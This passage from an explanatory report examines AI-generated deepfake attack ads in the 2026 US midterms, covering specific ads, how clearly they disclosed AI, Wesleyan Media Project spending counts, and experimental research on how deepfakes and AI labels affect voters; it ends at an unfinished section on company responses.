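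Mike Collins, a Georgia congressman who later became Ossoff's Republican opponent, released an AI-generated video of Ossoff in November 2025. His campaign made it from Ossoff's official Senate portrait, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Jon Ossoff warned about deepfakes. Now he is one* (2025). The AI Ossoff says he has just voted to keep the government shut down and wouldn't know whether that hurts farmers, because "I've only seen a farm on Instagram". He adds that people on food assistance are not at his fundraisers in New York or California, according to AccessWDUN's *Rep. Collins unveils AI ad criticizing Sen. Ossoff over government shutdown*.

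The real Ossoff had voted against ending the shutdown, so the ad combined a true vote with a made-up admission of contempt. Collins's spokesperson said that the campaign would be "at the forefront" of new tactics that get past "lopsided legacy media coverage", but he did not argue that the words were accurate. Avoiding that coverage is a reason for a campaign to make its own videos, but it does not explain why it had to invent a quotation. Ossoff's campaign declined to comment to Reuters, though it had told the Atlanta newspaper that it would not use deepfakes to fabricate opponents' words.

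The Republican committee in Loudoun County, Virginia, released three AI ads in February. One cut between real footage of Governor Abigail Spanberger's response to the State of the Union address and AI video of her promising "commie socialist Marxism". The phrase is too crude for most viewers to believe, but with a subtler script the same editing would be hard to spot, because the genuine clips make the fake ones look real. Spanberger's spokesperson declined to comment, and the committee did not reply to Reuters.

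#### The "throuple" ad

Massie, a Kentucky Republican who had often opposed Trump, faced a primary in May 2026 against Ed Gallrein, whom Trump had endorsed. Early that month, a super PAC called MAGA KY released an ad with the line "Thomas Massie caught in a throuple!" Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums but must stay independent of candidates. MAGA KY's main funders included the hedge fund manager Paul Singer and the casino owner Miriam Adelson, according to WKMS's *AI 'deepfake' ads attack Massie and Gallrein in northern Kentucky GOP primary* (2026).

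The ad showed Massie dining and holding hands with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ilhan Omar, then checking into a hotel with them. The PAC presented the scenes as security-camera footage and tabloid photographs. The narrator explains the metaphor by saying, "He's cheating with the squad on the America First movement" (James, 2026, *Massie blasts AI ad as 'disgusting and defamatory'*). "The squad" is a nickname for a group of left-wing House Democrats that includes Ocasio-Cortez and Omar.

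White text at the bottom labeled the ad satirical and AI-generated. The narration is consistent with satire, since the supposed affair is about how Massie votes. But people trust security footage because it looks unstaged, and anyone watching with the sound off would see what looked like proof of an affair. Massie called the ad "beyond the pale" and an insult to older voters who don't know that AI exists. He lost the primary and partly blamed AI videos, according to TheWrap's *Thomas Massie Says He Lost Republican Primary Over $25 Million MAGA Campaign*.

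Massie's supporters had used AI first. About a month earlier, an ad from the Kentucky 4th PAC showed Gallrein, a retired Navy SEAL, running away from a Trump rally and from a battlefield where Trump was still shooting. The narrator says, "Woke Eddie Gallrein tucked his tail and ran." The battlefield scene is obviously fictional, but the rally scene is plausible, and the ad had no apparent disclosure. Gallrein's spokesperson shared a statement from a retired colonel who called the ad an "insult to all veterans" and told Massie to apologize and take it down. Massie could not take it down, because the PAC was independent of his campaign.

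In Maine, a PAC supporting Jonathan Bush for governor ran an ad made entirely of deepfakes of his Republican rival, Robert Charles. One shows Charles holding bags of money with Barack Obama's hand on his shoulder.

### September to November

The autumn ads used many of the same methods. In a September 4 ad, the Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for Senate Republicans, accused Ossoff of spending more on hair and makeup than any other politician in Washington. It used AI images of him and told him to "put down the mascara", according to *Ossoff Holds Virtual Conference as New Makeup Ad Drops* (Buis, 2026). In a clip on the video site Grabien, apparently about this ad, Ossoff said it should come down immediately and Collins should condemn it. He also brought up Collins's own deepfakes.

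By October, the invented scenes in AI-generated ads included defaced Bibles, expensive dinners and a board game with a "Death to America" card, according to an Axios report quoted in Political Wire's *The AI Attack-Ad Nightmare Is Coming True* (2026). Republican groups also used AI to show their opponents next to Hillary Clinton or Ocasio-Cortez, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026).

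Attack ads have linked candidates to unpopular colleagues for decades, usually by placing two photographs side by side. Viewers understand that an editor paired the photographs, but an AI-generated image of the same two people at one table suggests that they met. The candidate then has to deny a meeting that never took place, as well as answer the political point.

### How clearly did the makers label the ads?

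More than 70 percent of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). The labels on the rest varied widely.

| Ad | Maker | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Rush's endorsement | Jackson's campaign | Rush explains the AI voice aloud |
| "Throuple" | MAGA KY | A full sentence in white text at the bottom |
| Schumer | NRSC | "AI GENERATED" in small, see-through text in a corner, plus a YouTube notice |
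| Talarico | NRSC | "AI GENERATED" in a corner, mostly fainter and smaller than at the start and end |
| Cornyn dancing with Crockett | Paxton's campaign | Small text at the end |
| Gallrein fleeing | Kentucky 4th PAC | None apparent |
| Wesley Hunt, a third Senate candidate, as a "show dog" | Cornyn's campaign | None |

The NRSC labeled the Schumer and Talarico videos, but it made the label on the Talarico ad faintest while the fake Talarico was talking. Public Citizen's Robert Weissman called that label "all but invisible" and compared it to an admission of wrongdoing in *Talarico Deepfake Proves Urgent Need for Federal AI Protections*. Paxton's campaign put its notice after the dancing, when many viewers would have stopped watching.

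Even when an ad has a readable AI label, news coverage may leave out the disclosure. In late 2025 the NRSC released an ad about "Team Ossoff", in which AI-generated announcers wrongly said that Ossoff wanted immigrants accused or convicted of violent crimes on his team. Both the video and the press release disclosed the use of AI, which met the NRSC's own standard. The next day Newsmax, a conservative news outlet, wrote about the ad without mentioning that it used AI, as the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) pointed out.

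### Why campaigns used AI

The simplest explanation is cost, because making an ad can be too expensive for a small campaign and AI removes much of the need for actors, locations and crews. Adrian Shelley, Public Citizen's Texas director, told Tuquero that falsehoods like those in the Talarico ads would once have required "a full movie studio". A county party committee could now make three such ads. Brady Smith, a Republican strategist, told Reuters that the technology was cheap and easy enough for local groups and candidates for minor offices to use.

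AI-generated ads are also quick to make. The NRSC released its Schumer video eight days after Punchbowl News published the quote, while the shutdown was still going on. No camera had recorded the embarrassing remark, but AI let the committee turn it into a more convincing video than ordinary editing could have produced.

The controversy also helped the NRSC, because journalists who report that an ad is fake usually repeat what it said, which gave Talarico's old posts free publicity. Dale reported that the committee saw little downside in deepfakes. The committee's anonymous defender called AI "consistently effective" at drawing attention to opponents' statements but offered no figures.

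Campaigns had been more cautious in 2024. A November 2025 study by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, found that they feared a bad reaction from the press and the public. Isabel Linzer, a policy analyst at the center, told Tuquero that the Trump administration's regular use of AI images had since helped make them seem normal. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, described a kind of arms race in which campaigns copy a rival's tactic rather than risk falling behind. Rodriguez made a similar argument when people criticized the Schumer video: "Adapt & win or pearl clutch & lose."

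The White House's example may also explain why Republicans used AI more. California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, posted many AI videos mocking Trump, including one that showed Trump crying in handcuffs, but in March the Democrats' national campaign committees had not yet run AI ads like the NRSC's.

Beyond ads, the NRSC used AI to analyze data and find new small donors, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). Some Republican operatives used MiroFish, a program that forecasts public opinion by simulating people, to test how events might affect voters.

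## How much was spent on AI-generated ads, by whom, and how many were disclosed?

Campaigns, parties and outside groups spent about $187 million showing AI-generated ads before the midterms, less than 2 percent of all political ad spending. Republicans and their allies paid for most of it. Of the 220 ads that researchers had found by October 11, 27 percent disclosed the use of AI. Nearly all these figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a Wesleyan University group that tracks political advertising. The totals are minimums, because nobody can reliably spot every use of AI in an ad.

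### The totals through the year

The Wesleyan Media Project published its first count on May 28 in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026). It updated the count on September 4 in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) and on October 15 in *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). The October details in the table come from Rogelberg and from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026).

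| Count | Ads | Spending | Republican share of ads | Republican share of spending | Ads with a disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric Update, mid-March | At least 15 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Wesleyan Media Project, May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | Not given | 48% |
| Wesleyan Media Project, September 4 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 83% | 31% |
| Wesleyan Media Project, through October 11 | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 88% | 27% |
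| Deck, after the vote | Not given | $187 million | 90% (probably of spending) | Not given | Not given |

The March figure comes from a separate count. Biometric Update had counted at least 15 ads by mid-March, while 13 of the 33 ads on Wesleyan's first list premiered before April.

The figures published in October are confusing because some were out of date. On October 6, Ridout, Franz and the project's third director, Erika Franklin Fowler, gave the September count of about $80 million and almost 170 ads. On October 24, Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, put the total at over $100 million, using Ridout's estimate for early October. By then the project had published its figure of $137 million, so reported spending appeared to rise and then fall.

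The source of the $187 million is less clear. Deck credits Loreben Tuquero, the journalist who had fact-checked the Talarico ads, but does not say who calculated the total. The Wesleyan project almost certainly did. Deck describes the total as more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which implies spending of no more than about $62,000 that year, consistent with Wesleyan's figure of just under $50,000. The project may have given Tuquero the total directly, since the Wesleyan Media Project's list of releases, *2026 Elections* (2026), had no post-election report on AI ads as of late November.

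### How the project counts

The project gets its data on political ads, including estimates of what advertisers pay to show them, from the ad-tracking company AdImpact. Wesleyan's researchers identify the ads that used AI from disclaimers and from reports by journalists or AdImpact. Their coders, many of them students, also flag ads that look AI-generated, and the team checks these before adding them to the list.

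That estimate covers the cost of showing the ads, not making them. The project counts an ad's full cost even if AI made only part of it, so Harry Dunn's ad with the golden basketballs would count in full because of one brief shot. The $187 million is therefore what campaigns spent on airtime and online placement for ads that contained some AI. They may have spent very little on the AI itself.

All three Wesleyan counts use the same basic method, but the search became more thorough. In May, the coders had just started and were behind on recent ads, so the first list depended heavily on news reports, disclaimers and obvious deepfakes. By September, the researchers were also looking for AI visuals that weren't deepfakes. Some of the increase from 33 ads to 164 is therefore due to better searching, but the project has not published an estimate of how much.

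The autumn increase is easier to trust. Total spending on AI-generated ads rose by about $60 million in the 14 weeks between the first two counts, then by another $57 million in just over five weeks. Campaigns advertise more as an election approaches, so AI ads may not have become a larger share of all campaign advertising.

### What the count misses

Subtle uses of AI are the clearest gap. Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, said in May that his team could catch the obvious deepfakes but missed less obvious uses. A coder will probably notice an AI-generated Barack Obama patting a candidate for governor of Maine on the back, but not a two-second AI-generated handshake. An AI-written script leaves no visible sign. Greenwood cites a survey by the consultants' trade association in which 83 percent of political professionals said they used AI tools for work at least once a week, up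 from 59 percent a year earlier.

The count also leaves out posts that nobody paid to promote. Jonathan Lockwood, who lost a Republican congressional primary in Oregon, posted many AI videos on social media. OPB (2026) reported in July that the state was investigating whether he had broken its disclosure law. Videos like his can draw many viewers without adding to the spending total. The same is true of the Russian fakes about Talarico, which reached people through bots and influencers.

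Even for paid ads, spending is a poor guide to how much attention an ad got. Ken Paxton's campaign made one of the best-known AI ads of the autumn, in which Talarico rewrites the Book of Genesis. But the Wesleyan Media Project found that the campaign spent only about $670,000 on all its ads between September 28 and October 11. Outside groups on both sides spent $74 million on the same race in those two weeks.

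Wesleyan's list of AI ads may also omit radio ads, such as Brian Shortsleeve's ad with the cloned voice of Maura Healey. AdImpact's data includes radio, but Wesleyan described its list as covering broadcast television, digital ads and connected TV (streaming on a television set).

The project has not published a breakdown of AI spending by medium either. Warner wrote to Google and Meta but to no television station, so it is hard to tell how much of the spending his requests could have affected.

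### Why reports give different Republican shares

Reports put the Republican share at 70 to 90 percent, depending on the date and on whether they counted ads or dollars. The remainder includes Democrats, independents and groups without a clear party. In October, 81 percent of the ads came from Republicans, 12 percent from Democrats and 7 percent from others.

Republicans accounted for a larger share of the spending than of the ads, partly because they relied more on outside groups. Federal law entitles candidates, but not outside groups, to a television station's lowest rates shortly before an election. In Senate races between September 28 and October 11, the Republican side spent 36 percent more than the Democratic side but got only 20 percent more broadcast spots.

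That can't be the whole explanation, because in September Democrats spent more per ad than Republicans, with 11 percent of the ads and 14 percent of the money. Sponsors without a clear party brought the average down, with about 9 percent of the ads but only 3 percent of the money. Republicans then accounted for about 95 percent of the spending added between the September and October counts.

Deck's figure of 90 percent is probably a share of spending, although he describes it as a share of the ads. In October about 42 of the 220 ads were not Republican. If those 42 were now only a tenth of the total, the list would have grown to about 420 ads in three weeks, with every new ad from a Republican sponsor. A 90 percent share of spending is more plausible, because it would mean that Republicans paid for about 95 percent of the last $50 million, the same proportion as in the previous period.

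Republicans accounted for 88 percent of spending on AI ads. Their share of overall ad spending in Senate races in early October was about 58 percent, so buying more ads overall does not fully explain their lead in AI ads. Travis Ridout, another of the project's directors, told Rogelberg that Republican voters were more likely to accept AI ads because leaders such as Trump had supported the technology. Republican consultants were also more likely than Democratic ones to use AI every day, according to the survey Greenwood cites.

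The public reports do not rank the sponsors of AI ads. The Wesleyan Media Project listed the biggest advertisers for May 11 to 24, including MAGA KY, which made the "throuple" ad, at $2.25 million, and the rival Kentucky 4th PAC, at $2.02 million. But those figures cover all of each group's ads, whether or not they used AI.

### How many ads disclosed AI?

The share of AI ads with a disclosure fell from 48 percent in May to 31 percent in September and 27 percent in October. Much of the early decline probably comes from how the researchers searched rather than from advertisers becoming less honest. Labeled ads were overrepresented on the first list because searching for disclaimers finds only labeled ads. Coders could later add unlabeled ads that no journalist had written about.

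The later drop is harder to explain that way. Only about 9 of the 56 ads added between September and October had a disclosure. The coders may still have been catching up, or the groups that joined the campaign late may have cared less about disclosure.

In September, unlabeled ads made up 69 percent of the ads but 78 percent of the spending, so sponsors spent about 60 percent more on the average unlabeled ad than on the average labeled one.

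The true disclosure rate for all AI ads is probably below 27 percent, since unlabeled ads are much easier to miss. Many of the missed ads may be fairly harmless, though, because a convincing AI-generated background shot is harder to spot than a fake speech by a famous politician.

The project counts an ad as disclosed if it has a disclaimer, whether or not viewers would notice it. The notice in Paxton's Genesis ad appears at the 20-second mark, according to Dale Leal. An ad with a faint label in the corner, like the NRSC's Talarico video, would also count.

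#### Did the unlabeled ads break state rules?

Nobody appears to have published the disclosure rate by state. Greenwood reported that the AI ads ran in 34 states and that 30 states required some kind of disclaimer, so at least four of the 34 required none.

Even in the other states, an unlabeled ad may have been legal. The most common type of state law requires labels on deepfakes, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*. An AI-generated factory or crowd of strangers would often need no label under such a law, and neither would many ads shown long before an election. The 73 percent of ads without a disclosure therefore far outnumber the ads that broke the law. To measure compliance, researchers would need to know where and when each ad ran and whether it showed a real person doing something they never did.

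### Was it nearly a quarter of midterm ad spending?

AI ads probably made up between 1 and 2 percent of all midterm ad spending, though some press coverage put the share at nearly a quarter. By late October, AdImpact estimated total spending at more than $10 billion, according to Dale Leal, who called the AI ads "a drop in the bucket". AdImpact's *Republicans Hold Aired Spend Advantage in Senate Battlegrounds* gives an updated projection of $11.6 billion for the whole cycle. The $187 million spent on AI ads is 1.6 percent of that total.

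The share was about as small earlier in the year. By May, the project had found $19.7 million in AI ads, while spending on congressional and governors' races was just under $2 billion. That is about 1 percent, although the two totals may not cover exactly the same races.

Nearly a quarter of $11.6 billion would be about $2.8 billion. For the claim to be true, Wesleyan's researchers would have had to miss more than nine-tenths of the spending on AI ads. That is conceivable only if AI ads are defined much more broadly, for example to include every ad whose script was polished with a chatbot. No one has measured spending under that definition, which is broader than what most people mean by an AI-generated ad.

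Candidates and outside groups spent about $100 million on the Ohio Senate race alone between September 28 and October 11. The project found only $137 million in AI ad spending nationwide over the entire campaign up to that point.

### How much did spending grow from 2024?

Spending clearly grew a lot, but the ratio of more than 3,000 to one means little because the 2024 figure is so close to zero. The average ad on Wesleyan's October list cost about $620,000 to show. If the researchers had missed one ad of that size in 2024, the ratio would fall from about 3,700 to under 300.

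In July 2023, a super PAC supporting Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign aired a television ad in Iowa in which an AI copy of Trump's voice read one of his posts. A statewide television campaign normally costs far more than $50,000, so the 2024 figure probably leaves that ad out.

The Wesleyan Media Project also seems to have looked less systematically for AI ads in 2024, since it called its AI count "a new line of analysis" in May 2026. Its ad data for the autumn of 2024 came from Vivvix CMAG rather than AdImpact. Even if advertisers spent $5 million on AI ads in 2024, a hundred times what the project found, the 2026 total would still be about 37 times as large.

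## Do political deepfakes change what voters believe or do?

In experiments, political deepfakes can damage viewers' opinion of the people they show, even when viewers know or suspect the videos are fake. These experiments mostly measure attitudes rather than votes, and there is no good evidence that deepfakes have changed the result of a US election. Labels on deepfakes don't reliably repair the target's reputation, though they can hurt the sponsor's. Politicians can also gain support by falsely calling a true story fake, but in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, this mostly failed when the evidence was a video.

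### Can people tell a deepfake from real footage?

People are getting worse at spotting deepfakes because the fakes are getting better. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested student volunteers, about 118 by the researchers' estimate, on clips from seven video generators, most released since December 2025. Each clip showed one person giving a speech, sitting for an interview or talking to the camera, as politicians do in many campaign videos. In each session, a student judged 30 silent five-second clips, half of them fake, from DF26 and two older collections.

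The students correctly identified 76.0 percent of DF26's real clips but only 52.6 percent of its fakes. They caught 74.5 and 69.8 percent of the fakes in the two older collections.

Shykula and colleagues describe 52.6 percent as near chance, which slightly understates how well the students did. Someone who saw no difference between real and AI clips would call both kinds fake equally often. The students called 53 percent of the AI clips fake but only 24 percent of the real ones, so they noticed some difference. With equal numbers of each, they would have been right about 64 percent of the time.

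The results also varied by generator. The students caught 76.5 percent of the fakes from Grok Imagine but only 25.2 percent of those from LTX 2.3, an open-source model that was used to animate a frame from a real video. They mistook real clips for fakes about as often, so they apparently couldn't tell the LTX clips from genuine footage. Mike Collins's campaign used a similar method to make its fake Jon Ossoff from his Senate portrait.

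Voters might do better than these students because they hear sound and may know how a senator normally talks, or worse because nobody has told them to look for fakes. Most of the students attended technical universities, and *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) found that people with more experience with AI tools were better at spotting fake videos.

*Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024) describes a British experiment in which participants tried to pick the one deepfake out of five videos. Only 21.6 percent succeeded, when guessing would give 20 percent.

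### Does a deepfake change opinions of its target?

In experiments, political deepfakes often change what voters believe or do, but written falsehoods may work about as well. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) tested homemade deepfakes about invented political scandals on 443 people. Some got the false story as a video, while others got it as text or AI-generated audio. The deepfakes gave people false memories of the scandals and, in some cases, cut their stated intention to vote for the politician by up to 20 percent. However, the deepfakes were not consistently more effective than text.

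The 20 percent figure is the largest drop the researchers found, so it isn't a good estimate of the typical effect. They also explained the deception to participants, and a follow-up with 300 people found no lasting change in beliefs or memories. A full explanation can apparently undo the harm, but few voters who see a deepfake while scrolling will get one.

*Can deepfakes manipulate us*, a review of the research, describes two experiments in which people rated false messages as more vivid and credible as deepfakes than as text. But a more believable message doesn't necessarily change more votes, and neither result disproves the finding about text in *An Average Joe*.

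The review also covers two experiments with deepfakes of politicians making disrespectful or out-of-character remarks. Participants thought less of the politicians afterward, and in one experiment this happened even though they did not find the video credible. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a newer study in which deepfakes similarly reduced support for the candidates they targeted, and fact-checks did not fully restore it.

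Emotion may explain this. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, said in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that seeing a public figure do something bad can leave negative feelings even if the viewer knows the scene is synthetic. If so, voters may like Thomas Massie a little less after seeing a fake scene of him checking into a hotel with two congresswomen, even if they know it never happened. Calling such an ad an obvious joke would then be a weaker defense than it sounds.

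None of this evidence shows how people vote. Participants in an experiment watch the whole video, usually with no opposing ad, and answer a researcher's questions about it, while a voter may half-watch it in October, see 30 other ads, and then vote for their usual party.

### Does a label undo the damage?

Warning viewers that a video is fake seems to help less than lawmakers assume. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. Researchers showed participants deepfakes of people confessing to crimes or moral wrongs and warned some participants that the videos were fake. Many of those warned still used the confession to judge guilt, including some who accepted that the video was fake.

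The researchers made their own deepfakes, so participants could not have seen them before, and filmed real versions with the same script for comparison. The experiments are fairly small, but they weaken the case for relying on labels alone, as most state laws on political deepfakes and several of Warner's requests do. The warnings in the experiments were also much more noticeable than the faint corner text on the NRSC's Talarico ad.

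Adding reasons to distrust the speaker may not make a warning more effective either. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* used a deepfake of a supposed witness accusing someone else of a crime, the same form as the Russian videos of a fake former student accusing Talarico. The warning worked no better when the researchers also gave people grounds to doubt the witness.

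Some coverage of AI labels cites a study that is much less relevant to campaign videos because it tested written messages. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 people read policy arguments on subjects such as paying college athletes. Some were told that an AI model had written the message, some that a human expert had, and some nothing about the author. The labels changed who people thought had written the message but did not significantly change how persuasive it was. That is reasonable, because an argument can be sound whoever wrote it. A label on a deepfake gives viewers more important information, because it means the event shown never happened.

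### Does disclosing AI hurt the sponsor?

An AI disclosure on a political ad can change what voters think of a candidate, at least when they know little else about that candidate. In 2024, Scott Babwah Brennen and his colleagues at New York University showed people ads by fictional candidates, some with an AI disclosure and some without. More than 1,000 people took part, according to a press report quoted on Slashdot. The researchers based their two disclosures on state rules, including Michigan's. People who saw a disclosure rated the candidate in the ad as less trustworthy and less appealing, whatever the candidate's party, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*.

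The results for attack ads surprised the researchers most. Viewers rated the attacker and the target about equally when the ad had no AI label. When it had one, they rated the attacker lower, but their opinion of the target did not change, as Brennen explained in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). The effects were small, however, and many viewers did not notice the label.

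The penalty came from disclosing AI, and it applied to harmless uses as well as deceptive ones. Campaigns therefore have an incentive to leave off the label, since they avoid the penalty unless someone catches them. This may partly explain why only 27 percent of the AI ads researchers had found by October 11 had a disclosure.

The American Association of Political Consultants' foundation ran a similar test, adding AI disclaimers to a mix of real and fake videos, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026). Voters paid closer attention to videos with noticeable disclaimers, but they trusted those videos less and were less receptive to their message. FiftyPlusOne does not report how many people took part or how large the effects were, so the finding deserves less weight than Brennen's.

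Research on commercial advertising is mixed. TV Technology's *Study* describes an industry test of four kinds of AI label on 900 Americans, which found no decline in any measure of an ad's performance. *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that consumers were more likely to prefer ads made by people. Neither finding transfers easily to politics, because few shoppers treat a product ad as evidence about someone's character.

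#### What the polls measured

Americans were wary of AI well before the autumn ads. FiftyPlusOne collected three polls from the spring of 2026:

| Poll | Date | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Marist University | March 2–4 | 85% thought AI-generated political content would spread misinformation about the midterms |
| Siena University and The New York Times | May 11–15 | 16% of registered voters called AI "mostly good" and 35% "mostly bad" |
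| Reuters/Ipsos | May 15–18 | 10% said AI had a positive impact on society |

Talarico tried to use this distrust. In one ad he walked through a warehouse of televisions playing Republican deepfakes of him, and another carried the words "Made by humans, not AI", according to Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026). Sarah Kreps of Cornell told Axios that Ken Paxton had risked a backlash with his AI ad and would probably have done better to rely on Talarico's quotes alone.

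The polls do not show that such a backlash happened. They covered AI in general and were conducted months before most of the ads ran. A voter can also dislike an ad's methods and still believe its claims about the opponent.

### The liar's dividend

Deepfakes may also help politicians who have something to hide. Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for the support a politician gains by falsely dismissing a true story as fake. Supporters can also dismiss real footage without the politician having to say anything. In January 2021, some of Trump's supporters suggested that a genuine video in which he conceded the 2020 election was a deepfake.

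Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the idea in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, published in 2024. Participants read or watched reports of real scandals involving politicians, then saw an invented response in which the politician called the story misinformation, apologized, simply denied it or said nothing. When claiming misinformation, the politician sometimes stressed that nobody could know what was true anymore and sometimes tried to rally supporters against opponents.

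Both kinds of claim raised support for the politician. They worked better than apologizing or staying silent, and at least as well as an ordinary denial. The researchers wrote in Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* that the claims also worked on people across the political spectrum.

The claims worked against written reports but were largely ineffective against video, and a fact-check could eliminate the gain. The experiments also found no reduction in general trust in the media.

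The result for video may no longer hold, because it depends on people thinking video is hard to fake, and video generators have improved a great deal since the original experiments. Repeating those experiments with 2026 voters would be fairly cheap and might be the most useful new study on this question.

Nate Persily of Stanford Law School told Axios that he worries more about people dismissing real content as fake than about people being duped. *Can deepfakes manipulate us* cites some evidence of wider distrust from Vaccari and Chadwick, whose research found that deepfakes made people trust news on social media less. Kreps also warned that constant vigilance is tiring, and that people may start to assume content is fake until proven otherwise. The students made that kind of mistake when they took nearly a quarter of DF26's real clips for fakes, although researchers had asked them to look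 for fakes.

Sponsors of deepfakes can give their targets a milder version of the same excuse. Paxton's autumn ad mixed Talarico's real remarks, some out of context, with phrases he had never said. Talarico could truthfully complain about "fake AI videos", and voters who heard him may have assumed the real remarks were invented too. Paxton could have avoided this by playing recordings of Talarico where they existed.

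### What happened in earlier elections?

Most reviews of the 2024 elections found little sign that deepfakes had mattered. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research center, found almost no evidence that AI had affected that year's European elections, according to Vice's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election* (2024). PolitiFact reported that people spreading falsehoods in the United States still mostly used older methods, such as staged scenes and real pictures with false descriptions.

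The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* makes the strongest case that AI mattered little. Some of the 78 were not deceptive. For example, a California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a cloned voice to talk to voters. Where people did set out to deceive, simple edits made without AI could have served a similar purpose.

There are two reasons to be careful with this record. First, experts quoted in PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* thought that safeguards and new laws had limited the harm in 2024. If they were right, the lack of greater harm is a reason to keep those protections. Second, researchers saw only part of what circulated. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* describes the evidence as "glimpses", drawn partly from examples that people had submitted to an archive.

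*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) studied AI-made and altered images on social media and found that most came from accounts with small followings and reached few people. Highly realistic fakes were rare but got more engagement than most other political deepfakes, so an average across all deepfakes can understate how much attention they get.

The American midterms were different because campaigns paid to show voters AI-generated ads. A group that buys television time for a deepfake does not have to wait for it to spread, so the small audiences in Canada are a poor guide to the reach of the 2026 ads.

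### Did the midterm results show that the ads failed?

Republicans and their allies paid for most of the AI ads, but the party lost both chambers. Talarico, one of the year's most deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race. After the vote, Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI.

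The headline may be right, but the results can't prove it because they don't show how the same races would have gone without the ads. Republicans might have lost by more. The president's party usually loses seats in a midterm, and AI ads made up less than 2 percent of political ad spending, so many other things also affected the vote. Sponsors also chose where to run the ads. If they spent most in close races or on candidates already in trouble, a simple comparison would make the ads look useless even if they had helped.

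A win by the side that used AI videos does not show that the videos had any effect. Massie partly blamed AI videos for his primary defeat, but Trump had also endorsed his challenger. In Indonesia, a party posted a video of an AI-generated Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorsing its candidates. Suharto's son-in-law, whom the party supported, soon became president, as Michigan Public reported.

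A realistic effect would also be hard to measure. Suppose a third of voters watch a deepfake, and it lowers support for the candidate it targets by one percentage point among them. The candidate would lose about a third of a point statewide, which could decide a very close race but is far too small for an ordinary poll to detect.

Even an experiment would have to be enormous. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference *d* between two groups, by the usual statistical standard, researchers need about this many people in each group, where *p* is the share who support the candidate:

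*n* = 15.7 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Reliably detecting a one-point difference in an evenly divided race takes about 39,000 participants per group. If *An Average Joe* had split its 443 participants into just two groups and asked a yes-or-no question about voting, it could have reliably detected only a difference of about 13 points or more. Small experiments can find large effects, but they can miss small ones, so they can't show that an effect is zero.

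### How large is the threat?

Experiments support three concerns about deepfakes fairly well: viewers often fail to spot new fakes, the fakes can hurt a target's reputation, and warnings don't fully repair the damage. People alarmed by deepfakes also worry about harm that wouldn't show up in any single election result. One person quoted by Michigan Public after the 2024 elections described "a general polluting of the information ecosystem where people just started to give up."

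Showing that political deepfakes harm elections would require evidence that their effects last until people vote, and that a deepfake does more harm than the same accusation in an ordinary ad. Showing that they erode trust would require surveys that follow the same people over time and separate the effect of deepfakes from the other reasons Americans distrust politicians and the media. Experiments that measure opinions just after a video can't do this.

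Skeptics think deepfakes mostly replace older kinds of deception. They can cite the finding that text sometimes works just as well, the reviews of 2024 and the small audiences in Canada. Many AI ads may not be meant to change minds. Rahmanan (2026), in *How Political Ads Became More Bizarre Than Ever*, suggests that getting people to watch and share an ad has become as important as persuading them. FiftyPlusOne speculates that some AI videos are aimed mainly at online influencers who already support the candidate and can bring in donations and followers.

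A lack of evidence that political deepfakes affect voters does not show that the effect is tiny. To show that, skeptics would need large experiments with the actual 2026 ads that rule out all but very small effects. They would also need to study local races, where a few hundred votes can decide the result and there may be no reporter to check a video. Most of the 2024 reviews looked at national elections, which are the hardest kind to swing.

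The evidence so far gives more support to skeptics who doubt that deepfakes will change who controls Congress, though it also supports concerns about harm to the people in the videos. The most useful test would compare two versions of one ad, such as the NRSC's Schumer deepfake and the same quote over a photograph. Researchers could show each version to a large random group of voters and ask about Schumer a few weeks later to measure how much the deepfake itself added. Nobody appears to have published such a test of any 2026 ad.

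## What did the companies do after the letters?

No company seems to have publicly answered Warner's March letters, and none announced that it would adopt his 16 measures. Some did part of what he wanted. OpenAI added an invisible watermark to its images, and YouTube offered politicians a tool for finding fakes of themselves. Google, however, had dropped the visible watermark from Gemini's images by October. Every AI tool the Brennan Center tested in 2026 produced convincing election fakes. Most of the useful steps continued earlier work or had other likely causes, including a California law, so the letters deserve little credit for them.

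### Did any company reply?

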